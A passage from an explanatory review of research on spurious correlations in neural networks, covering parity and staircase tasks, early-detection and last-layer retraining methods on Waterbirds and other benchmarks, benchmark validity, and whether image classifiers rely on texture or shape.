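| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Copying x₁ gives the right staircase value in six of the eight rows but the right parity in only four, which is no better than chance. Even knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the parity without the third. A network can therefore learn a staircase one term at a time, but it gets almost no useful signal from a parity until it has found the whole combination. Both kinds of function get harder to learn as the number of inputs grows, but parities get harder much faster.

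### How the cue slows the intended evidence

When the cue and the intended evidence are both parities, a cue that uses fewer inputs has a large advantage from the start, provided that it predicts the label well enough. In a network with *n* inputs, each extra input in a parity weakens the first gradient step towards it by a factor of roughly √n.

Once the network has learned the cue, it learns the intended evidence more slowly. As in the exclusive-or task, it gives the label that the cue suggests a probability of 1 − ε, so each aligned example has an influence of ε on the weights and each conflicting one has an influence of 1 − ε. Multiplying by how common they are gives a total of

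(1 − ε) · ε + ε · (1 − ε) = 2ε(1 − ε)

Without a spurious correlation, the network would initially give every label a probability of one half, and the total would be ½. The spurious correlation therefore multiplies the gradient towards the intended evidence by 4ε(1 − ε).

| ε | Gradient multiplied by | Initial slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
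| 0.01 | 0.04 | 25 times |

Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with two-layer networks of 100 hidden units, trained on a constant supply of new examples. The time needed to learn the intended evidence changed little until about 80% of the examples were aligned, and then rose steeply. Simpler cues generally caused longer delays, which makes sense because the network learns them sooner and the slow period starts earlier. Even a cue almost as complex as the intended evidence caused some delay. The networks eventually learned the intended evidence perfectly, even with a minority share of 1%. With a limited training set, the delay instead led to lower final accuracy.

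### Separate parts, and a shortcut that stays

In these networks, almost every hidden unit ended up responding mainly to either the cue's inputs or those of the intended evidence. The units that learned the intended evidence had not responded strongly to the cue early in training.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for this division in networks trained on photographs. They refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the label and once to predict the cue, and counted the units with large weights. For Waterbirds, 135 units had large weights for the bird, 72 for the background and six for both. This is weak evidence of separate parts, because choosing 135 and 72 units at random from the 1,622 active ones would also give an overlap of about six. For the celebrity faces, the overlap was 12 units, and chance would give about 14. The artificial tasks provide firmer evidence because the researchers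 could see which inputs each unit used.

When the spurious correlation was strong, the network kept the shortcut even after learning the intended evidence. If the intended evidence contributes γ₁ to the margin and the cue contributes γ₂, the margin is γ₁ + γ₂ on examples where the cue agrees with the label and γ₁ − γ₂ on examples where it conflicts. When 10% of examples conflict, the value of γ₂ that minimises the loss is 2.2 if γ₁ is zero and still about 1.2 if γ₁ is 3. Qiu and colleagues write that this value approaches zero as γ₁ grows without limit, but their loss formula gives 1.1, which strengthens their argument. When the cue agreed with the label in only about 60% of examples, the networks gradually lost the cue.

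This persistence helps explain why last-layer retraining works. In the parity task, refitting the last layer on balanced data cut the average weight on the cue's units from 0.97 to 0.01, while the weight on the other units fell only from 1.53 to 0.57.

### When the early mistakes are the wrong ones

When the cue is a simple parity and the intended evidence is a harder one, the network goes through a phase in which it follows the cue almost completely, so the examples it gets wrong are the ones where the two conflict. Staircase functions have no such phase, because the first term of each function helps predict the label from the start and the network learns the easy parts of both at the same time. At any early checkpoint, it gets some conflicting examples right because it has learned part of the intended evidence, and some aligned examples wrong because it has not finished learning either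 function.

Qiu and colleagues used the Jaccard score to measure how well the inferred minority matched the real one. The score is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are conflicting, and the network misclassifies 60 of those and 140 aligned ones. The inferred and real minorities share 60 examples and together contain 240, so the score is 0.25.

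Just Train Twice and SPARE both had Jaccard scores below 0.5 throughout training on two hard tasks. The first task used a 10-input staircase as the cue and a 14-input staircase as the intended evidence, with a minority share of 10%. The second stacked two photographs, with a truck or car as the cue and a cat or dog as the intended evidence, and had a minority share of 5%.

The table shows the final accuracy averaged over groups, converted from the researchers' correlation scores.

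| Task | Trained without the correlation | Ordinary training | Best early-detection method | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 88% | 78% | 64% | 81% |
| Stacked photographs | 85% | 69% | 58% | 78% |

Every early-detection method they tested did worse than ordinary training. Last-layer retraining did better, but it used balanced data, which requires knowing the groups.

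The staircase task may exaggerate the failure. A staircase function's two values are equally common only if it has an odd number of inputs, and this task used functions with 10 and 14 inputs. By the published definition, about 69% of the training labels would be +1, so some early mistakes may have been examples with the rarer label. The stacked photographs are the better test because their classes are balanced.

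### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Qiu and colleagues argue that early-detection methods look good because the common benchmarks contain unusually simple cues. On Waterbirds and coloured digits, as in the parity task, training has a clear early phase in which the network follows the cue. On datasets such as MultiNLI, training is less regular, and the cue is part of the sentence's meaning. They also point out that, on real datasets, balancing the classes often works about as well as more elaborate methods.

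Supporters of early detection can reply that simple cues are the most important ones to correct, since Qiu and colleagues themselves found that these usually delay learning of the intended evidence most. Yang and colleagues' theorem also holds only under stated conditions, which a cue no easier than the intended evidence may not meet. Results on UrbanCars, which has two cues, and Restricted ImageNet, where nobody planted one, are some evidence that early detection works beyond the easiest cases.

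A low Jaccard score also does not prove that a method will fail. Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds imply a score of only about 0.3 for their error set, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. The fall in final accuracy on the hard tasks is much stronger evidence against these methods than the poor overlap is.

The reply about simple cues is only partly convincing, because the truck-or-car cue was hard and still lowered accuracy from 85% to 69% under ordinary training. Someone with a new dataset usually does not know how easy its cues are. If they guess wrong, the method does worse than no correction, so it is risky to use without group labels to check it.

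### Choosing a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use early learning to select training data. Their theory includes an explicit condition for the early phase, which in the terms used here is

strength of cue · (1 − 2ε) > strength of core feature

If this holds, then for some time after training begins, the expected loss is above its starting value on conflicting examples and below it on aligned ones. The condition matches the example from Yang and colleagues' theorem if strength means *s*². At ε = 0.05, a cue with an *s*² of 2 satisfies the condition, but one with an *s*² of 1 does not.

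The method does not depend on stopping at the right moment. It trains a first network to rely on the cue and, after each epoch, gives every example a weight of

exp(−loss / median loss)

An example with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with three times the median gets 0.05, so the first network learns mostly from examples it already fits well. A second network then trains with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its outputs. This pushes the second network towards other evidence, as in product-of-experts training on sentence pairs.

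Each example gets two scores, its average loss over training in each network. A high score from the first network suggests that the example lacks the usual cue, and a high score from the second suggests that its intended evidence is hard to recognise. To select 10% of the data, the method starts with examples that have high scores from the first network. It fills any remaining places with other examples, spread evenly over the range of scores from the second network. An ordinary network then trains only on this subset.

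The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.91%, from 81.15% for ordinary training with balanced classes. Training on a random tenth of the data gave only 62.15%. Training on a random tenth with balanced groups gave 92.67%, so the method came close to the accuracy possible with group labels without using them. Average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%.

On coloured digits with a 0.5% minority share, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.61% to 83.37%. Yang and colleagues reported 0% for ordinary training with balanced classes at the same minority share, so the size of such gains depends heavily on how well researchers train the baseline.

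To check that the two scores measured different things, Fazla and Hashemi trained separate networks on the birds alone and the backgrounds alone from Waterbirds. These networks' losses closely resembled the corresponding scores. But the weighting strengthens whatever the first network learns early. If that network learned the cue and the intended evidence together, as in the staircase task, its score would reflect both. The four benchmarks in their main comparison include neither the staircase task nor the stacked photographs on which the earlier methods failed.

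## Birds on land and water: whether the correct evidence is learned too

On the hard tasks where early detection failed, last-layer retraining still did better than ordinary training. This method keeps a network's features and refits only the final linear layer, so it can work only if those features already contain the intended evidence. Researchers disagree about whether the features contain it when a network relies on a shortcut. Many of the relevant results come from the Waterbirds dataset.

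### The four groups

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs labelled by species and pasted each one onto a picture of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

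| Group | Cue and label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the training total and the size of the smallest group. The full breakdown comes from *ExMap* (2024), a method for finding groups without labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four training figures with the two kinds of bird swapped. This must be a mistake, because it would make landbirds on water the smallest group.

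In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird is on each background, because otherwise there would be too few birds on mismatched backgrounds to measure accuracy reliably. Researchers therefore usually compute average test accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

### The case that networks ignore complex evidence

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that a network can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. They measure simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative ones a value below it, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four.

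Researchers trained networks on inputs with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which features a network used, they replaced a feature's values in the test data with random ones drawn regardless of the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Randomising all 49 complex features at once had no effect on the predictions and left the distribution of the network's outputs essentially unchanged. Yet when the simple feature was absent from the training data, the same networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

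Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four large convolutional networks relied only on the digit, and randomising the vehicle made no difference. One of these networks scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. Later papers call such stacked images Dominoes.

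In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. They had fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they had memorised many of the exceptions.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. More importantly, randomising an input tests only the predictions, so it can miss information in the network's internal features. Shah and colleagues prove a stronger result for a network with one hidden layer. After a few large training steps, its weights on the complex feature have barely changed from their random starting values, so it has not learned that feature.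 The proof does not extend to deep networks.

### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested what networks learn about the birds in Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on several versions of the dataset, and tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
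|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training images for the network in the third row included no birds on the wrong background. The network misclassified most images in its worst group when the backgrounds were present, but when they were removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on images without backgrounds.

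This is possible because, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, the network's output for an ordinary image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score for the correct class, and the background adds 3 if it matches the bird and subtracts 3 if it does not. The total is 5 when the background matches and −1 when it conflicts, so the network misclassifies the conflicting image. On a grey background the score is 2, so the network classifies the bird correctly.

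The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Yet it scored 75.2% on ordinary images, close to the 73.8% of the network trained on the standard mix. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore hurt performance about as much as misleading ones. The first row is a fairer comparison for the standard mix, because that network saw just as many backgrounds in training but could not use them to predict the label.

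Kirichenko and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the network had to classify the background, with the bird as the cue. With a 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% with the birds removed. On the coloured digits, swapping the label and the cue removed the harm, because colour was much easier to learn than shape. On Waterbirds, the harm is similar in both directions, which suggests that birds and backgrounds are about equally easy for a network with ImageNet weights to learn. The dataset is therefore a weak test of Shah and colleagues' claim, which concerns cues that are much simpler than the intended evidence.

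### Decoding the intended evidence

Dominoes images are a harder test, but covering the digit does not settle what the network has learned about the picture below it. A black top half looks more like a one than a zero, because a one has fewer white pixels, so the network may go on using the top half. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used decoding:

1. Train the network on the biased data in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
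2. Run held-out images through the network and record the numbers that enter its final linear layer. In a ResNet-50, there are 2,048 for each image.
3. Balance these images by keeping the whole of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. With the Waterbirds validation set, this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a new linear classifier that predicts the label from the recorded numbers.
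5. Measure its worst-group accuracy on test images.

With two classes, the new classifier gives one of them the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where *h* is the list of recorded numbers, and *w* and *b* are the weights and the constant that step 4 adjusts. On Waterbirds there are more weights than images, so the classifier could easily memorise the images. To prevent this, Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that sets many weights to zero. For their main benchmark results, they also repeated steps 3 and 4 ten times and averaged the weights.

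Balancing the images makes the new classifier favour the intended evidence, because the background then indicates the correct class only half the time and giving it weight does not help. In the example above, the background's 3 points would shrink towards zero, while the bird would keep its influence.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied this to three kinds of Dominoes image. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one. The bottom half determined the label and showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the kind. The networks started from random weights, so the features could not have come from earlier training on ImageNet.

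When the top digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 0% for all three kinds of image, much as Shah and colleagues would predict. Decoding still recovered the lower digit with about 99% accuracy. For cars and trucks, decoding was only about as accurate as a control network, which scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The control was a network trained only on the top digits, so nothing in its training encouraged it to learn about the lower pictures. Decoding the lower pictures from this network was 92.5% accurate for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Accuracy for clothes and vehicles was about the same with the networks trained on whole images, so it is no evidence that this training taught them anything about the lower half. Only the lower digits showed a clear gain, with 99% accuracy after training on whole images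 compared with 92.5% for the control.

By contrast, when the top digit matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, decoding beat the control for all three kinds and came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the lower pictures alone. Conflicting examples were enough even at 1% of the data, which fits the estimate from the exclusive-or task that rare conflicting examples delay learning of the intended evidence but don't prevent it.

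The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues tested perfect correlations and examined the networks' predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues confirm that result, but show that the learned features often contain the intended evidence when the correlation has a few exceptions, and occasionally even when it has none.

### Using the new layer to correct the network

Decoding becomes a correction method if the new linear classifier replaces the network's final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting, and it is the standard form of last-layer retraining. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO. Unlike group DRO, last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out data.

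| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. The network could not have learned to recognise birds from the small balanced set alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

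Refitting the last layer works better on balanced data that the network has not seen before. On the celebrity faces, refitting on balanced training images gave 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for held-out images. When the researchers left blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer, the result was 89.0%. A likely reason is that a network that has memorised the few blond men in its training data already classifies them correctly, so they provide little information about which features work on new ones.

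Someone with a new dataset may not have balanced data or group labels. *ExMap* instead makes a heat map for each image, clusters similar heat maps and treats the clusters as groups for last-layer retraining. It reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on the celebrity faces, close to the results with real group labels. It failed on some photographs in which people or other birds appeared beside the bird being classified.

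Retraining the last layer also helps show whether group DRO teaches a network better features or only gives better weights to features that ordinary training learns too. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO and other correction methods, before and after retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the score of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six datasets, none of the correction methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining, so better weighting of the features explains most of the gain.

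Worst-group accuracy can also fall sharply while the features stay useful. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network with a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. Refitting that network's last layer raised it to 88.0%.

### How much came from ImageNet

Networks trained on Waterbirds normally start from ImageNet weights. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so some of the features that decoding finds may predate training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out each stage of training in turn. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer.

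| Training before the refit | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet features alone gave 88.7%, so training on the bird images added only about four points. ImageNet features probably also account for much of the high scores on grey backgrounds, even for the network that had never seen a conflicting image. These scores show that ordinary training on biased data preserves useful bird features, but they are weak evidence that it creates them.

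Before the refit, the network trained without ImageNet had an average accuracy of 88.0%, below the 95% that a rule using only the background would get. So it had not learned even the background cue very well, probably because 4,795 images are too few to train a large network from random weights. Its 53.9% therefore does not show that the background prevented it from learning about birds.

The celebrity faces are stronger evidence for Kirichenko and colleagues' view. Training on that dataset alone gave 85.0%, compared with 73.1% from ImageNet features. The dataset has far more training images than Waterbirds, and the network learned useful features for hair colour from them, although it also relied on gender. Results on coloured digits also support this view. A small network without pretraining scored 0% on the worst group when colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, and refitting its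 last layer raised this to 80.4%.

### When the intended evidence is noisy

Waterbirds is also a favourable case because the bird always determines the label, while the background matches it only 95% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that last-layer retraining depends on this difference. In their model, the label is the intended evidence plus random noise of size η(core), and the cue is the label plus random noise of size η(cue). A two-layer linear network minimises its training loss by giving the intended evidence a share α of the weight and the cue the rest, where

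α = η²(cue) / (η²(core) + η²(cue))

The noisier feature gets less weight. The intended evidence gets 90% of the weight if η(core) is 1 and η(cue) is 3, and 10% if those values are swapped.

In the simplest case, the network passes only this one mixture to its last layer, so retraining can rescale the mixture but cannot separate its parts. Restoring the intended evidence to full weight means dividing everything by α, which gives the cue a weight of 0.11 in the first network and 9 in the second. The cue is pure noise in the new data, so the second network must either use too little of the intended evidence or add a lot of noise.

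Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that learn several mixtures. When the intended evidence has less noise than the cue, the error after long training and a refit is at most

1 + η²(core) / η²(cue)

times the lowest possible error, or 1.11 times in the first case. When the intended evidence has much more noise than the cue, the error stays far above the lowest possible. The theory assumes a linear network, unlimited data and extremely small training steps, but an experiment on Dominoes images agreed with it. Starting from ImageNet weights, training on the images improved the result of a later refit when the intended evidence was less noisy than the cue. When it was noisier, the trained features did worse than the original ImageNet ones.

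The red and green digits that Pezeshki and colleagues used are on the unfavourable side of this condition, because colour predicted the given labels better than shape did. Disputed or careless labels could have the same effect in real datasets. Ye and colleagues propose finding prominent features without using the labels, freezing them, and training the remaining features with the labels. This helped most when the features were very noisy, raising accuracy by about 4.5 points over the methods they compared it with.

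The network trained on Dominoes images with two digits did not use all the information that could be decoded from it, since it followed the upper digit whenever the two disagreed. Waterbirds provides stronger evidence that the correct features are used, because the original network classified the birds correctly once the backgrounds were removed. It was already using the bird features, but the background had outweighed them.

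### Which layers hold the shortcut

Refitting the last layer treats everything before it as a single block. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divide networks into six blocks and measure how much each contributes to the loss of accuracy. In their account, biased training can damage features by making the cue more prominent, which they call encoding, or by making the intended evidence harder to recover, which they call forgetting.

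The method combines parts trained on clean data, where the cue is uninformative, with parts trained on biased data. The error rates below are invented, and all apply to clean test images.

| Features trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| clean data | clean data | 10% |
| clean data | biased data | 30% |
| biased data | clean data | 15% |
| biased data | biased data | 40% |

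Encoding is the difference between the last row and the second, or 10 points. Both last layers learned from biased data, so the extra error must come from features that made the cue easier to use. Forgetting is the error that remains after last-layer retraining, which is the difference between the third row and the first, or 5 points. The comparison is with a separate network trained on clean data, so the term does not mean that the network once learned something and then lost it.

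Splitting the network at other points shows where the damage occurs. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the combined networks alongside the original ones, so that each part could adapt gradually to the others, as it would in normal training. They tested four architectures on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces, and small photographs watermarked with a digit.

No single block accounted for the shortcut. Early layers contributed most to encoding the cue, and later layers contributed most to forgetting the intended evidence. The blocks interacted, so their separate contributions usually did not add up to the total. In networks that started from ImageNet weights, the dataset and architecture explained 87.0% of the variation in where encoding occurred. The choice of optimiser and how often the cue matched the label together explained 62.3% of the variation in where forgetting occurred.

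These results are evidence against always intervening at the last layer. If later layers have lost the intended evidence, refitting the last one cannot recover it. Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend deciding separately for each dataset and architecture which layers to change.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores how much individual units, rather than layers, depend on the spurious cue. It found that units only partly separate the cue from other features, to a degree that varies between architectures. In the parity task, almost every unit specialised in one or the other. Where units mix the two, a new last layer cannot ignore those units without also losing other features, but it may be able to cancel the cue by combining several units.

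### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Last-layer retraining does well on Waterbirds, but this may not predict how well it does on other datasets. Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies and found that correction methods often rank differently on different benchmarks. The rankings on Waterbirds and the celebrity faces agreed only mildly. Methods that ranked high on Waterbirds tended to rank low on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

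They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different correction methods should get different worst-group accuracies, so that the benchmark can rank them. The benchmark should agree most with others whose spurious correlations cause similar difficulty.

For the third criterion, they measure difficulty with *K*, their comparison of networks trained with and without extra weight on the small groups. They then check how quickly agreement between two benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* between the benchmarks grows. In the table, the two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks' results falls per unit of difference in *K*; higher is better.

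| Benchmark | *K* | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Celebrity faces | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Toxic online comments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, meets none of the three criteria. MultiNLI meets the first two but not the third, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results also cast doubt on it. When they left its minority groups out of training, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.0%. On Waterbirds, the same change lowered it from 74.9% to 31.9%. If negation words were the main reason for the poor results on MultiNLI, removing the minority groups, which contain the counterexamples, should have lowered accuracy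 there too.

The conflicting results on Waterbirds and NICO++ count less against last-layer retraining than they first seem to. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, so discouraging use of the cue did not help there, and a method designed to discourage it has little to correct. The ranking of methods is not settled even on Waterbirds. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, LISA, which trains on selected mixtures of examples, performed best.

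Their third criterion only compares benchmarks with one another. If most benchmarks shared a flaw, such as cues that pretrained networks separate unusually easily from the intended evidence, their results could agree and still be misleading. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating *K* and choosing a method that works well on the benchmark with the closest value. This requires group labels, so it cannot help with a cue that nobody has noticed.

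## Texture, shape and colour: which cue an image classifier prefers

In Waterbirds, the background is known to be the spurious cue because Sagawa and colleagues pasted it in themselves. In ordinary photographs, it is harder to tell which cues are spurious. An elephant's outline, wrinkled skin and grey colour all belong to the elephant and all help predict the label. Researchers disagree about which of these cues image classifiers use, partly because they test for them in different ways.

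### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. A common view in the 2010s was that these networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The researchers first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But a network trained on photographs may fail on drawings just because they look unfamiliar, so the researchers then built more natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

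The test images were made with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories, and the textures from 48 pictures of surfaces such as fur. For man-made objects, the texture picture showed many of them together, such as bottles side by side. Of the 1,280 resulting images, 1,200 combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 category icons.

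The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The preference for texture seems to come largely from the training data. Networks that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still ranked the right label in their top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. It also ranked the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, though starting from ImageNet weights probably helped.

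*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on images whose shape and texture indicate different classes learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. But for every architecture and training objective studied, networks trained on ordinary images still relied mostly on texture.

Texture is also an unusual kind of shortcut, because an elephant still has the same skin texture in new photographs. It counts as a shortcut if the developers want the network to recognise objects by shape, or need it to work on images whose fine detail is noisy or distorted.

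### Objections to the forced choice

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. A network may follow the more prominent of two cues when they conflict, yet still classify ordinary images well without that cue. The test, which uses images with conflicting shape and texture, also leaves out colour.

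They raise three objections to the experiment's design. The texture images, such as the crowds of bottles, also contain colour and pieces of shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered their choices towards shape.

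Geirhos and colleagues had run two control experiments that bear on these objections. In one, people told to ignore shape and choose by texture still showed a substantial shape bias, so the icons are unlikely to explain the human result. In the other, the texture filled only the object's silhouette, on a white background. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, which suggests that the textured backgrounds had exaggerated it. Geirhos and colleagues caution that these images separate shape from texture less clearly.

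### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid of squares and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape as well, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, they used a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps most edges.
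- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
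|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training. But modern training often cuts out or mixes parts of images, so the second version may have been trained on damage that resembles shuffling.

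The most important cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. Disrupting shape hurt performance most on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to texture, probably because fields and housing estates look more like patterns than like objects with distinct outlines. A texture bias therefore cannot be a fixed property of convolutional networks.

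### Comparing unequal damage

A defender of the older test can reply that shuffling does more damage than the filter, and Burgert and colleagues' own measurements support this. On scales where an unaltered image scores 1, the filter reduced the texture score to 0.52, while 6 × 6 shuffling reduced the shape score to 0.18.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network. They then calculate *J*, which is how far apart the categories are divided by how spread out the images are within each category. The damage done by an alteration is

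SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

An alteration that lowers *J* from 2.0 to 1.5 has a Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0.25. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture by blurring the images and disrupted shape by warping them smoothly, which avoids the hard edges that shuffling creates. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

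Matching the damage only partly explains this reversal. In Jiang and colleagues' first comparison, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse with blurring than with warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy with blurring and 72.3% with warping. The new alterations therefore account for much of the change. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from local shape. The SDI also depends on the chosen measurements. If these are more sensitive to warping than to blurring, a mildly warped image will have the same SDI as a severely blurred one.

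One of Burgert and colleagues' findings holds even if their alterations do unequal damage to the images. Shuffling the squares of an image left their texture measures unchanged, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 kept just 27.6%. The edges between the shuffled squares explain some of this loss. When the researchers drew such edges on unshuffled images in a 4 × 4 grid, the network kept 80.9% of its accuracy, compared with 54.8% when they also shuffled the squares. The network must therefore use how the parts of an image fit together. It is still unsettled whether the network relies on this more than on texture, because the ranking changes with the alterations.

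Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find a different fault in the older test. Its shape share doesn't measure how often a network identifies either cue, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in only 21%.

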